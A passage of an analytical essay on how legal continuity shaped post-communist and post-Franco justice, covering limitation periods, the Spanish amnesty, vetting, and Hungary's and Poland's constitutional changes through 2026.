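A legal transition happens only where the veto holders agree to it, and this biases any comparison with other kinds of transition. In the numerical illustration, rulers who put their chance of successful repression at 63 per cent choose reform, while those who put it at 90 per cent send in the army. If democracy lasts longer after legal transitions, the legal procedure may not be the reason, because those countries had rulers who were weaker or more reluctant to use force to begin with.

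The choice of cases adds to the problem. Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer include only constitutions that a democracy adopted or that were in force mostly under democracy, and leave out those that remained largely authoritarian. This suits a study of how democratic constitutions work, but an opposition cannot use the results to estimate its chances of getting a democratic constitution by insisting on legality. McFaul similarly complains that the earlier literature on pacts concentrated on successes. He notes that in Angola two rival powers were deadlocked for decades without ever agreeing on a transition to democracy.

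Comparing a country with its own past removes the bias from lasting differences between countries, such as geography, but not the bias from whatever changed just before the negotiations. Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer argue that when power is dispersed, parties have to cooperate on a constitution and can defend it afterwards. Dispersed power might therefore explain both the agreement and the better democracy, and the agreement itself might contribute less than it seems to.

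Poland's experience in 1981 helps to show the limits of what the law could do. Solidarity had close to ten million members that year, far more than when the Round Table opened in 1989. But Moscow was pressing for a crackdown, the army carried it out, and the Sejm's power to amend the constitution was of no use to anyone who wanted democracy. If the opposition had resolved in 1981 to seek change only through a two-thirds vote of the Sejm, it would have had to wait more than seven years, without knowing whether the wait would end.

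## Old crimes under inherited law: amnesty, limitation periods and vetting

Under legal continuity, every old statute stayed valid until repealed or annulled, including those that protected people who had killed or tortured for the old regime. Limitation periods, which set a deadline for prosecuting a crime, kept running or had already expired. Amnesties, which cancel criminal liability for a whole class of acts, still applied. The dictatorship's appointments of judges and policemen also remained valid.

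A new parliament can easily change such rules for future acts, but changing them for past acts is harder because a state under the rule of law is not supposed to punish people under laws made afterwards. The new democracies therefore had to decide whether a murderer shielded by a dictatorship could escape prosecution because the dictatorship's deadline had passed.

Hungary's courts discussed the problem most fully. The new Constitutional Court reviewed old laws as people challenged them, a process its president, László Sólyom, described as random and fragmentary in Acta Juridica Hungarica (1991). He called the whole transition a "revolution under constitutional court control".

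### Hungary tries to restart the clock

On 4 November 1991, the thirty-fifth anniversary of the Soviet attack on the Hungarian revolution, parliament passed a bill by two deputies of the governing MDF, Zsolt Zétényi and Péter Takács. It covered treason, intentional killing and bodily harm resulting in death, committed between 21 December 1944 and 2 May 1990. If the state had failed to prosecute for political reasons, the limitation period would start again on 2 May 1990, the day the first freely elected parliament took office.

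The bill would have revived some expired cases and extended the deadline for others. Suppose the limit for a killing was twenty years. A soldier who shot a demonstrator in November 1956 could not have been charged after November 1976, but the bill would have let prosecutors charge him until May 2010. For a killing in 1980, it would have moved the deadline from 2000 to 2010.

Máthé (2022), in *Attempts at Justice during the Regime Change in Hungary*, describes the debate from the side of the bill's supporters. They argued that the bill created no new crimes, since killing had always been illegal, and changed only the deadline for prosecution. They also pointed out that Hungary had changed limitation rules retroactively after 1945 to deal with war criminals. Judges could reduce sentences without limit, because the main purpose was to name those responsible. The Christian Democrats expected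 about fifty people to face charges. The leader of the liberal opposition replied that it was often difficult to tell whether a crime had gone unprosecuted for political or other reasons.

President Árpád Göncz did not sign the bill but sent it to the Constitutional Court. The communists had sentenced him to life imprisonment after 1956, so he had no obvious motive for protecting them. *Decision of the Czech Constitutional Court*, a teaching text, lists the three questions he put to the court: whether restarting the limitation period violated legal certainty, whether it punished people without a valid law, and whether the bill's terms were too vague.

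### Decision 11/1992

The court answered yes to all three and struck the bill down unanimously in March 1992. Its argument went roughly like this:

1. Hungary had changed its political system by legal means, so the old law remained valid, and there were not two classes of law, one from before 1989 and one from after.
2. The state therefore had to treat the old limitation rules like any other valid law.
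3. Limitation rules affect whether a person can be punished at all. A change to them can apply to past acts only if it helps the accused.
4. Once the period had expired, the state had lost its right to punish. To revive that right was to impose punishment without a law that allowed it.
5. "Political reasons" was too vague a test for a period of forty-five years, during which both politics and the definitions of the crimes had changed.

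Sonnevend (1997) notes that the court explicitly started from the principle of legality, and used the case to settle how the new state should treat both the old regime's laws and later laws meant to undo its injustices. In the court's view, the constitution gave nobody a right to substantive justice, and legal certainty took precedence over justice, which the judges called "always partial and subjective". They added that the rule of law could not be enforced against the rule of law.

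The third step was decisive. The bill's supporters regarded a limitation period as a matter of procedure, which parliament may change without altering what counts as a crime. The court saw it as part of the law that determines liability, so reopening an expired case was little different from creating a crime after the event. Ádány and Varga, in *Decision 53/1993. (X. 13.) AB*, point out that common-law countries tend to have no general time limit for prosecutions, which makes it hard to argue that the rule of law requires one. But the court's argument required only that Hungary had a limit and that it had expired.

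### The state that would not prosecute

A limitation period encourages the authorities to act while the evidence is fresh, and eventually relieves people of the threat of prosecution. Both purposes assume a state that is trying to catch criminals, but after 1956 the Hungarian state had ordered the crimes. According to the explanatory memorandum to the bill, the period could not run, let alone expire, unless the state had first been willing to prosecute. Csaba Varga (2011), in *Nehézségek az alkotmányos átmenetben*, makes the related criticism that the court relied on the letter of a criminal code that had no rule for cases in which the state was an accomplice and prevented prosecution.

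The court held that the state bears the risk of failing to prosecute, whatever the reason. This rule is sensible when the police are lazy or unlucky, but much less convincing when the person who benefits belonged to the party that blocked the investigation. He cannot say that he relied on the limitation period, because it was the party that had protected him.

In December 1993 the Czech Constitutional Court upheld a law that excluded the years from February 1948 to December 1989 from the limitation period for a crime if the state had failed to convict or acquit for political reasons. Forty-one deputies had challenged the law. The court reasoned that limitation presupposes a state willing to prosecute, and that without one, "legal certainty" would mean the immunity that criminals had enjoyed from the beginning. The court accepted that Czech law, too, had carried over from the communist period.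 It held that this continuity was compatible with a break from the old regime's values, and it interpreted the inherited rules according to the new values.

The Czech reasoning on limitation periods is better, but as the Hungarian opposition had pointed out, somebody still has to decide which cases the old authorities dropped for political reasons. This is easy when the army committed a massacre, but it may not be when a drunken policeman killed a man in a village.

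### The route through international crimes

In February 1993 the Hungarian parliament tried again with a law on crimes committed during the 1956 revolution. It combined the grave offences in the Geneva Conventions of 1949 with "war crimes" as defined in a Hungarian law of 1945. The 1945 law had been used to convict real war criminals but also to stage communist show trials, and its definitions did not match those of international law. Göncz again asked the court to review the new law.

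In *53/1993. (X. 13.) AB (On War Crimes)* (1993), the Hungarian Constitutional Court kept to its earlier position that, for ordinary crimes, Parliament could remove a limitation period only if it had not yet expired under the Hungarian law in force when the crime was committed. But the court allowed an exception for crimes that international law itself defines and punishes. The constitution accepted the generally recognised rules of international law, so these were already part of Hungarian law. According to Ádány and Varga, the test was whether the crime was a war crime or a crime against humanity under a rule of international law that bound Hungary, and whether international law required or at least permitted prosecution without a time limit. When a crime met this test, prosecutors could proceed under the conditions of international law, regardless of Hungarian limitation rules.

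This preserved legal continuity, because the judges applied a law that had existed in 1956. It was also somewhat artificial. Hungary had ratified the Geneva Conventions in 1954 but officially published only their titles, so a soldier in 1956 could hardly have looked up the rules he was breaking.

Parliament passed a revised law. The court annulled it too, but confirmed that prosecutors could rely directly on international law. According to Halmai, prosecutors investigated about forty shootings into crowds and brought charges in nine cases, and the courts convicted three people. To convict, the courts had to decide whether there had been an armed conflict in Hungary between the start of the revolution on 23 October 1956 and the Soviet attack on 4 November. In 1998 the Supreme Court found that there had not, but its review bench disagreed on the grounds that the armed forces had been waging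 war against most of the population.

One of the convicted men, a former officer named János Korbely, took his case to the European Court of Human Rights and won in 2008. The European judges found that the Hungarian courts had focused on whether the Geneva rules protected the victim and had not properly asked whether the shooting was a crime against humanity. The conviction therefore violated the ban on retroactive punishment, which the Constitutional Court had been trying to respect.

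Hungary took up the matter again in its 2011 constitution, whose preamble denies that any limitation period applies to "inhuman crimes" under the Nazi and communist dictatorships. As Verfassungsblog explains, this conforms to international law if "inhuman crimes" means war crimes and crimes against humanity, but is retroactive if the term includes lesser crimes. In December 2011 parliament passed provisions very close to the 1991 bill, partly with the votes of deputies who had not supported that bill while in opposition. By then few suspects were alive. The best known, the former interior minister Béla Biszku, died in 2016 before the courts had finished hearing his case.

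### Spain's amnesty of 1977

In Spain the main obstacle to prosecution was an amnesty law passed by the new parliament. The Congress approved it on 14 October 1977, four months after the first free election, by 296 votes to 2, with 18 abstentions. The opposition had demanded an amnesty for years because its members were in prison. The law covered all politically motivated crimes committed before 15 December 1976, the day of the referendum on the Law for Political Reform, including those that caused deaths. It set stricter conditions for later acts. Members of the Basque armed group ETA were among those freed.

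Article 2 extended the amnesty to offences that officials and police committed while investigating and prosecuting the acts the law forgave, and to offences by officials against people's exercise of their rights. This protected torturers, but the left accepted it in return for the release of the prisoners. Marcelino Camacho, the communist leader of Comisiones Obreras, who had spent years in Franco's prisons, told the Congress that his party had buried its dead and its grievances. Alianza Popular abstained.

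The amnesty mattered most for crimes from the later years of the dictatorship, because inherited law already barred prosecution for killings in the civil war. The usual limit for the gravest crimes was twenty years, and in 1969 Franco had declared all crimes committed before 1 April 1939 time-barred. That decree reassured Republicans who were still in hiding, but it also covered executions carried out by Franco's own side.

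### The Garzón judgment

In October 2008 Baltasar Garzón, an investigating judge at Spain's National Court, opened an investigation into the disappearance of more than 114,000 people between 1936 and 1951. He argued that the limitation period had not begun because the victims had been abducted and never found, so the crime of unlawful detention was still going on. He also held that an amnesty could not cover crimes against humanity. After the prosecutors objected, he gave up the case in November and passed what remained to local courts.

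Manos Limpias, a far-right organisation that calls itself a union, and another group then prosecuted him for knowingly making an unjust decision. In Spain private groups can bring such charges. On 27 February 2012 the Supreme Court acquitted him by six votes to one, but rejected almost everything he had argued:

- Crimes against humanity were not part of Spanish law when the killings took place, and judges could not apply the category retroactively.
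- It was unreasonable to suppose that somebody seized in 1936 was still in detention decades later, so the limitation period had expired.
- The amnesty was valid law, and only parliament could repeal it.
- Criminal courts exist to establish guilt, so they could not hold a trial merely to find out the truth about people who were dead.

The majority concluded that Garzón had interpreted the law wrongly but not dishonestly. It also defended the amnesty as the decision of an elected parliament, adopted with the support of nearly every party, rather than a law the victors had passed to hide their own crimes. This describes the vote accurately but does not fully answer the victims, because it is less clear that a parliament's power to forgive on behalf of the state lets it give up a tortured person's claim to an investigation. The deputies also voted in 1977 while Franco's officers still commanded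 the army.

Garzón did not return to the bench after his acquittal, because the same court had convicted him earlier that month over wiretaps in a corruption case. Victims had meanwhile turned to a court in Argentina, which accepted their complaint under universal jurisdiction, the principle that any country may prosecute certain crimes. In 2014 Spain's National Court refused to extradite two former officers accused of torture, ruling that the crimes were time-barred.

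### The memory laws of 2007 and 2022

Spain's parliament later passed two laws dealing with the past, neither of which repealed the amnesty. The 2007 law, usually called the Historical Memory Law, declared that Franco's political courts and their sentences had been illegitimate, but it did not annul the sentences, even those of people who had been executed. The government chose not to annul them because it did not want to reopen thousands of cases. The law also offered victims a certificate of recognition, improved some pensions, and helped families pay for opening mass graves.

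The Democratic Memory Law of October 2022 went further by declaring the courts illegal and their political sentences void, making the state responsible for finding the missing, and creating a special prosecutor. Its most disputed clause, Article 2, requires judges to interpret every Spanish law, including the amnesty, in accordance with international law, which allows neither limitation periods nor amnesties for war crimes, crimes against humanity, genocide or torture.

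The clause has had little effect in criminal cases, although it appears to repeal the amnesty for the worst crimes. The constitution forbids retroactive punishment, and an ordinary statute cannot override it. The Constitutional Court had already declined in 2021 to hear Gerardo Iglesias, a former communist leader who said that police had tortured him. In 2024, with the new law in force, it also turned away Carles Vallejo, a trade unionist who had been the first to rely on that law. A few lower courts were more willing to hear such cases. In September 2023 Julio Pacheco, who was tortured in 1975, became the first person to testify before a Spanish investigating judge about his own torture under Franco. No case under the law is known to have ended in the conviction of a Francoist official. The law's practical results have mostly been exhumations and the annulment of sentences, which do not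 require anyone to be punished.

### What Mazowiecki's "thick line" meant

Tadeusz Mazowiecki told the Sejm on 24 August 1989, before it elected him prime minister, that his government was drawing a thick line under the past. He said that it was not responsible for the debts it was inheriting and would answer only for what it did itself to rescue Poland from collapse. In context, he was telling Poles whom to blame for the state of the country, not announcing an amnesty, and no law ever gave the thick line legal effect.

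His critics nonetheless used it to name a policy of letting communists off, and the government's conduct gave them some reason to. Kiszczak ran the interior ministry until the summer of 1990, and his officers burned large numbers of secret police files in the government's first months. Parliament then dissolved the security service. About 14,000 of its officers applied to stay in state employment, and commissions approved roughly 10,000. Mazowiecki thought that a government surrounded by communist states, with communists in charge of its own army and police, could not risk a purge. His fear was reasonable in September 1989 but much less so a year later.

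In 1995 Poland passed a law very close to what the Hungarian court had forbidden. It started the limitation period for serious crimes by communist officials on 1 January 1990. Article 44 of the 1997 constitution made this a general principle by suspending the limitation period for crimes by public officials for as long as political reasons prevent their prosecution. In 2008 an appeal court upheld the convictions of a riot-police commander and more than a dozen of his men for shooting miners at the Wujek colliery in December 1981. Jaruzelski also went on trial, but he became too ill to continue and died in 2014 without a verdict.

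Legal continuity could also help the case for prosecution. In 2011 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the martial law decrees had been unlawful, partly because the Council of State had exceeded its powers under the communist constitution of 1952. The judges could judge the old rulers by that constitution because the new state had never treated it as void.

### Vetting in Poland and Hungary

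Vetting, or "lustration", means checking whether people in public posts had worked for the old secret police. Poland's first attempt failed. In May 1992 the Sejm ordered the interior minister to reveal which senior officials appeared in the files as collaborators. A week later he delivered a list that included President Wałęsa, and the government fell the same night. Within weeks the Constitutional Tribunal struck down the Sejm's order because it had been issued by resolution rather than statute and gave the people named no way to defend themselves.

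A 1997 Polish law required ministers, deputies, judges and other senior officials to declare whether they had worked for or collaborated with the secret services. Officials who admitted it could keep their posts, though the admission was made public, while those who lied were barred from office for ten years. In 1998 the Constitutional Tribunal narrowed the meaning of collaboration to conscious, secret cooperation in which the person had actually supplied information, so a signed agreement was not enough.

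In 2007 a new right-wing government in Poland extended the duty to file a vetting declaration to journalists, academics, company directors and others, perhaps 700,000 people in all. Bronisław Geremek, the former Solidarity negotiator, refused to sign a second declaration and risked losing his seat in the European Parliament. On 11 May 2007 the Constitutional Tribunal annulled large parts of the law. It accepted that a democracy may check the people who hold public power, but held that vetting must not serve as revenge or collective punishment and that each person needs a fair procedure. It removed several of the new groups from the law's scope, including academics and journalists in private media.

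Hungary's vetting law, adopted in 1994, was milder. Panels of three judges searched the files on holders of certain posts and published their findings about anyone implicated only if that person refused to resign. As Halmai describes, the Constitutional Court rejected parts of the law in December 1994. It considered the list of posts arbitrary because the list included people who made music programmes for state broadcasters but left out influential journalists in private media. The court also told parliament that it could neither destroy all the files nor keep them all secret. It reasoned that people with public power were entitled to less privacy than others, so the public had a right to know more about them.

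In Poland and Hungary, the courts limited vetting on grounds of privacy, equal treatment and fair procedure, all principles of the new constitutions. None of the limits depended on the validity of a communist law. Spain never vetted Franco's judges and police, who had stayed in office.

### Did the law cause the restraint?

| Country | Expired limitation periods | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Stayed expired, except for international crimes | The Constitutional Court, against parliament |
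| Czech Republic | Excluded the communist years | Parliament, with the court's approval |
| Poland | Restarted in 1990 for serious crimes by officials | Parliament, later confirmed in the constitution |
| Spain | Stayed expired; an amnesty covered later crimes | Parliament in 1977, then the courts |

All four states kept the old law in force until they changed it, yet they reached different results, so legal continuity cannot have determined the outcome in Hungary. A clean break would not have removed the difficulty either, because a revolutionary government that joined the European Convention on Human Rights would also have had to respect its ban on retroactive punishment. It would have had the same argument about whether the ban covered limitation periods.

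Political choice explains the restraint better than inherited law does. Halmai reports an unspoken understanding at Hungary's National Round Table that communist leaders would not be prosecuted. He also notes that repression in the later decades had been less severe in Poland and Hungary than in East Germany or Czechoslovakia, so fewer people demanded trials. In Spain, nearly every party voted for the amnesty, and later majorities have passed two memory laws without repealing it. Poland began with restraint and then abandoned much of it without breaking legal continuity.

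Hungary is the best case for the opposite view, that legal continuity prevented prosecutions. Its elected parliament wanted to prosecute, but a court stopped it by appealing to unbroken legality. The judges chose that reading of the law, however, and Czech judges who had inherited the same kind of legal order chose another. Parliament could also have overruled the court by amending the constitution. The MDF's coalition lacked the votes to do so, and the Socialists and the SZDSZ, who had the votes from 1994, did not want to.

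Legal continuity favoured the accused whenever politicians failed to agree. The old deadlines for prosecution and the old appointments stayed in force without anyone having to defend them, while those who wanted trials needed a parliamentary majority, a statute that would survive judicial review, and living witnesses.

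## Changing constitutions by their own rules in Hungary and Poland, 2010–2026

In April 2010 Fidesz and a small ally, the Christian Democrats, won 263 of the 386 seats in Hungary's parliament. Fidesz, a student group in 1989, had by then become the main party of the right under Viktor Orbán. The amendment rule that Hungary's negotiators kept in 1989 required a two-thirds majority, or 258 seats, so the two parties could write a new constitution alone.

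An earlier parliament had tried to prevent this. In 1995, while six parties were working on a joint draft, the deputies added a clause to the constitution requiring four-fifths of all deputies, or 309, to approve the detailed rules for preparing a new constitution. But they did not require four-fifths to repeal the clause itself, so two-thirds were enough, and the new majority repealed it in July 2010. Arato objected that the repeal defeated the whole purpose of the clause. He was right about the purpose, but the repeal was legal. Its legal basis was firmer than that of the Spanish reform of 1976, because the four-fifths clause was not declared unalterable.

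### The Fundamental Law of 2011

A parliamentary committee began work on the new constitution in 2010. The Socialists and the green party LMP left the committee that autumn, when the majority moved to restrict the Constitutional Court's power to review tax and budget laws. Government deputies introduced the text, called the Fundamental Law, on 14 March 2011. Parliament adopted it on 18 April by 262 votes to 44, with 1 abstention. The far-right party Jobbik voted against it, and the Socialists and LMP stayed away. The government had mailed voters a questionnaire but held no referendum.

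The preamble to the Fundamental Law refuses to recognise the communist constitution of 1949 and adds, "we proclaim it to be invalid". Yet the closing provisions state that parliament adopted the Fundamental Law under two sections of Act XX of 1949, the same constitution as amended. If the act had never been valid, it could not have given parliament the power to replace it. A defender can reply that the preamble condemns only the Stalinist text of 1949 and not the version of 1989, or that it is a political statement with no legal effect. Either reply would preserve the Fundamental Law's validity, but the declaration would then have little purpose except to deny the 1989 constitution any credit.

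Orbán called his victory a revolution in the polling booths. Like the negotiators of 1989, he claimed new legitimacy while acting under the existing law, but he needed nobody else's consent.

Fidesz also used its majority to bind later governments. Gizińska (2026), in *Amending Hungary’s Constitution to dismantle Fidesz’s grip on power*, counts about 35 areas, including tax and family policy, that the Fundamental Law reserved for "cardinal laws", which only two-thirds of the deputies can change. Fidesz filled the top judicial and supervisory posts for terms of up to twelve years. A Budget Council could veto the budget, and the president could dissolve parliament if it had not passed a budget by the end of March. A new government with an ordinary majority might therefore have lost office within a year of its election.

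### Whether a new majority could break with it

This problem became urgent in 2021, when six opposition parties united for the next election. They had some hope of winning a majority but very little of winning two-thirds of the seats. Lawyers began to argue about whether a new parliament could replace the Fundamental Law with only a simple majority.

Imre Vörös, a former judge of the Constitutional Court, thought the Fundamental Law had been void from the beginning. The 1989 constitution had forbidden anyone to seek exclusive possession of power and obliged citizens to oppose such attempts by lawful means. In his view, Fidesz had broken this rule by writing a constitution for itself, so the Fundamental Law could be set aside without a two-thirds majority. But the rule did not say who decides when a party has broken it. Fidesz had kept a similar prohibition in the Fundamental Law and accused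 its opponents of planning a coup.

Arato and Halmai cared more about how a new constitution would be made. They wanted an inclusive process and a referendum, so that the new text would be legitimate even if adopting it had to break the law. In November 2021 Arato and András Sajó, a former judge at the European Court of Human Rights, asked other scholars in an open letter whether democrats had to obey amendment rules that protected an autocratic government's constitution. Péter Márki-Zay, the opposition's candidate for prime minister, also wanted a referendum on a new constitution, even if he won only a simple majority.

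The American scholar Kim Lane Scheppele looked for a way to avoid the break. Hungary had accepted the primacy of European Union law, so she argued that a new parliament could disregard any Hungarian rules, including constitutional ones, that conflicted with it. This would have given a simple majority a legal basis for much reform. But EU law does not contain a complete constitution for Hungary, and Hungarian judges would have had to accept her reading.

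Most of these judges owed their posts to Fidesz, and this was the main practical argument against any break with the constitution's rules. Officials would have had to choose between a government that claimed popular authority and courts that declared its acts void. A break made with 51 per cent would also have set a precedent for later narrow majorities. But the wait for a two-thirds majority could have been indefinite, because Fidesz had written the electoral law and controlled much of the media.

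The opposition never had to decide. Fidesz won two-thirds again in April 2022, and when it finally lost, the winner had two-thirds as well.

### A new two-thirds majority

On 12 April 2026 Tisza, a centre-right party led by the former Fidesz insider Péter Magyar, won 141 of the 199 seats with 53 per cent of the vote, according to Uitz (2026), in *Out of Illiberal Christian Democracy*. It needed 133 to amend the constitution. The result resembled two earlier ones closely:

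| Election | Winners | Share of list vote | Seats | What they did with two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Socialists and SZDSZ | 53% | 278 of 386 | Shared the drafting with the opposition, and failed |
| 2010 | Fidesz and the Christian Democrats | 53% | 263 of 386 | Wrote a constitution alone |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53% | 141 of 199 | Passed two amendments and promised a new constitution |

The constitutional lawyer Tímea Drinóczi warned the next day, in Verfassungsblog's *Two-Thirds Majority Is Essential but Not Enough* (2026), that a two-thirds majority makes change possible but does not settle how to carry it out. She thought Tisza could avoid repeating Fidesz's methods only by making laws openly and slowly, with real consultation. She thought this mattered most if Tisza meant to remove office-holders by amending the constitution.

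Magyar's government took office on 12 May, and eight days later its deputies introduced the Sixteenth Amendment. Parliament adopted it on 15 June without any public consultation. It had three main effects:

- Nobody who has been prime minister for eight years in total can hold the office again.
- The Sovereignty Protection Office, which Orbán's government had set up against foreign influence in public life, lost its place in the constitution.
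- The state took over the founders' rights in the foundations to which Fidesz had transferred universities and other public assets, and it can now dissolve them and recover the property.

The first version would also have removed every state body's duty to protect Hungary's constitutional identity and Christian culture. Magyar himself proposed keeping that duty.

The limit on prime ministers counts every term since 2 May 1990. The pro-Fidesz daily Magyar Nemzet points out in *Magyar Péternek a jog csak a politika szolgálóleánya* (2026) that the limit currently excludes only Orbán. Uitz accepts that most people see it as aimed at Orbán, but adds that it also restrains Magyar.

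### The Seventeenth Amendment

The government published a much longer amendment on 22 June. Parliament passed it on 13 July by 139 votes to 6, while Fidesz boycotted the session, as Dawn's *Hungary’s parliament okays amendment to oust president* reported.

| Subject | Change |
|---|---|
| President | The sitting president's term ends the day after the amendment takes effect; parliament elects a successor until there is a new constitution, for five years at most |
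| Constitutional Court | Judges retire at 70, serve nine years instead of twelve, and elect their own president; the court can again review all tax and budget laws |
| Heads of the Supreme Court and the court administration | Six-year terms instead of nine; judges propose the candidates and can start a removal |
| Members of parliament | Nobody who has served twelve years can stand again, counting past service |
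| Cardinal laws | Taxes, public finances, state assets and farmland sales no longer need two-thirds |
| Budget Council | Loses its veto |
| Public assets | A new office traces and recovers those that somebody acquired or used unlawfully |

Several of these changes reduce the government's own power. The Constitutional Court can now strike down a Tisza budget, and the government has less influence over who leads the courts. Tisza itself did not need a shorter list of cardinal laws, since it had the votes to change them. The shorter list will mostly help the next government that has only a simple majority, whichever party that is.

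The term limit for deputies is much harder to defend. By Gizińska's count, it will keep 22 of Fidesz's 52 deputies out of the next election. Magyar Nemzet says it affects nobody in Tisza, which had never sat in parliament before. Gergely Gulyás, the leader of the Fidesz group, resigned over it. *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* (Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek, 2026), by three lawyers from the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, calls it the most problematic provision in the amendment. It had nothing to do with urgently repairing institutions, and the government could have left it for the new constitution.

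### Removing the president

The clause that removed President Tamás Sulyok caused the most controversy. Fidesz's majority had elected him in 2024 for five years, and Magyar called him Orbán's puppet. He had no direct mandate from voters, and about 70 per cent of Hungarians wanted him to leave office. He could delay laws by returning them to parliament or sending them to the Constitutional Court. In Magyar Nemzet's *Abszolút önkény* (2026), the constitutional lawyer Péter Hack, a former SZDSZ politician, says that no European president had lost office in this way since 1950.

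Nóra Chronowski, another constitutional lawyer, defends the removal in Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026). Sulyok had signed the Fifteenth Amendment in 2025 without comment, although it allowed the government to suspend the citizenship of dual nationals and supported a ban on Budapest Pride. He spoke out only when his own post was in danger. Chronowski argues that the clause was not aimed at a person, because parliament could legally have elected him again. This is unconvincing, because the government had been demanding his resignation by name for months.

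She also makes a comparison with 2011. Clauses at the end of the Fundamental Law had ended the terms of the president of the Supreme Court and the data protection commissioner in much the same way, and European courts later ruled against Hungary in both cases. She thinks the purpose distinguishes the two, because Fidesz was weakening the rule of law and Tisza is restoring it. But a judge cannot apply that test without deciding which party is better, and either party will be able to use the precedent.

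Amnesty International's Hungarian branch said that parliament should have used the existing impeachment procedure against Sulyok, according to Logos Press' *Hungary returns to EU rule of law controversy over constitutional reform*. That would have required proving an intentional breach of the law before the Constitutional Court, whose judges Fidesz had chosen. His critics' most serious complaint was that he had done nothing, which is difficult to prosecute. The procedure Amnesty recommended would therefore probably have left him in office. Fazekas and her colleagues argue more persuasively that his conduct could justify removal, but that the government hardly explained its decision, citing only an extraordinary authorisation by the voters.

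The public had five days to comment on the amendment. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026) notes that Hungarian law requires at least eight even for an ordinary government bill. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) criticises the new age limit for constitutional judges, comparing it with Fidesz's decision in 2011 to lower the retirement age for all judges to 62, which the EU's Court of Justice found unlawful. The new limit removed four of the fifteen constitutional judges, including the court's president, Péter Polt. Fazekas and her colleagues would have gone further and dismissed every judge whom Fidesz had elected without the opposition's participation. They argue that this would at least have been an objective test.

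Gizińska calls it a paradox that the government is amending the constitution in the same rapid, improvised way for which critics attacked Fidesz for years. The government answers that the changes are temporary. Much of the text is temporary, but Sulyok and the judges will not get their posts back when the new constitution takes effect.

### The old office-holders comply

Sulyok tried to prevent the amendment. On 29 May he asked the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, whether his removal would meet European standards. He also asked the Constitutional Court whether an amendment could end an official's term. Seven judges asked to withdraw from the case because of a conflict of interest, and the court took it off the agenda.

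After parliament voted, the president had five days to sign the amendment ending his mandate. The government had said it would start impeachment proceedings if he refused. He signed on 18 July, and Xinhua's *Hungarian president signs constitutional amendment ending own mandate* (2026) quotes his reason, that he had "no constitutional means of acting against this amendment". A president may check only whether parliament followed the procedure, and it had. HotNews.ro's *Preşedintele Ungariei promulgă până la urmă amendamentul constituţional care îi încheie mandatul* reports that in the same statement he called the amendment a shameful abuse of political power that had ended the democratic state founded in 1989. He left office at midnight the next day.

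The Constitutional Court reasoned in the same way. Fidesz had challenged the new rule on foundations, arguing that a clause about particular existing bodies was not a constitutional amendment, however it was passed. On 13 August the court refused to hear the case. According to ma.hu's *Visszautasította az Alkotmánybíróság a Fidesz egyik alaptörvény-módosítás elleni beadványát* (2026), it held that this was an objection to the amendment's content, which it could not review under the Fourth Amendment, passed by Fidesz in 2013. Polt and one other judge dissented. Népszava's *Döntött az Alkotmánybíróság, a kekvák ügyében elutasította a Fidesz kérését* reports that Fidesz had also challenged the president's removal, the age limit and the term limit for deputies. Under the court's reasoning, these petitions have little chance.

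On 11 August parliament elected András Baka president with 140 votes. The Fundamental Law had cut short his term as Supreme Court president, and he had won his case in Strasbourg. Fidesz boycotted the election because it did not recognise Sulyok's dismissal. Baka said in his speech that Hungarians could not build a new country on revenge (The Standard, *Hungary parliament elects former supreme court head Andras Baka as president*).

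The Venice Commission had meanwhile moved Sulyok's request from its urgent procedure to its ordinary one. Its experts returned to Budapest at the end of October, and Hungarian newspapers expected an opinion in December, about five months after he left office.

### Plans for another constitution

On 4 December 2026 Magyar published a draft law on how to write the new constitution. The public can comment until 15 January, and TASS's *Magyar announces start of drafting new Hungarian constitution* reports that he expects parliament to approve the framework in February and voters to decide in 2027. Portfolio's *Nyilvános az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló társadalmi egyeztetés* (2026) describes the proposed steps:

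1. Parliament asks the government to write the text, without a deadline.
2. A Constitution-Making Body of forty members comments on it. The governing party nominates ten, the parliamentary opposition six and parties outside parliament four. Civil organisations nominate seven, universities and research bodies ten, and the bar, the judges' council and the prosecutor general one each.
3. The government must explain in detail why it has rejected any of the body's proposals.
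4. Parliament's constitutional committee revises the text, and parliament votes.
5. Voters confirm or reject the result in a referendum.

This procedure is far more open than that of 2011, but it gives the opposition less power than it had in the 1990s, when five of the six parties had to agree. The opposition's six nominees will sit on a body whose advice the government may reject. Tisza's deputies can still pass whatever they like, so the referendum is the only real check on them. The Fundamental Law prohibits referendums on amending it, so the government must also ask parliament to allow one. A referendum would give Hungarians their first vote on a constitutional text since the transition, but Tisza's voters alone can carry it.

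### Poland without the votes

Poland's opposition won an election in October 2023 without a majority large enough to change the constitution. The Law and Justice party (PiS), which had governed since 2015, had never had one either, and had instead changed who held judicial offices. In 2015 President Andrzej Duda refused to swear in three judges whom the previous Sejm had validly elected to the Constitutional Tribunal, and swore in PiS's choices. A 2017 law let the Sejm, rather than judges, choose most members of the council that nominates judges. By 2023 that council had put forward well over 2,000 appointments and promotions.

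Donald Tusk's coalition took office in December 2023 with 248 of the 460 seats in the Sejm. In a full chamber, it was 59 votes short of the two-thirds needed to amend the constitution and 28 short of the three-fifths needed to override a presidential veto. Duda remained president until August 2025, and his successor, Karol Nawrocki, had run with PiS's support.

The coalition tried legislation first where it could. In 2024 it passed a bill to let judges elect their representatives on the nominating council again, and two bills to reform the Constitutional Tribunal. Duda sent all three to the Tribunal, so the disputed court would rule on its own reform. According to Uitz, the European Commission released frozen EU funds on the basis of an ambitious reform plan, much of which the president then blocked.

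Elsewhere the government acted without new statutes. On 19 December 2023 the Sejm passed a resolution calling for the repair of public television and radio, which had become PiS's mouthpiece. Such a resolution binds nobody outside the Sejm, but within a day the culture minister used the state's rights as owner under company law to dismiss the broadcasters' managers. A PiS statute had given the power to dismiss them to a separate media council, but the minister relied on a 2016 Constitutional Tribunal judgment against the way PiS had arranged these appointments. When Duda vetoed the broadcasters' funding, the minister put the companies into liquidation, which let him keep control of them. The Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights in Warsaw, which had criticised PiS's control of the media, said the method raised serious legal doubts.

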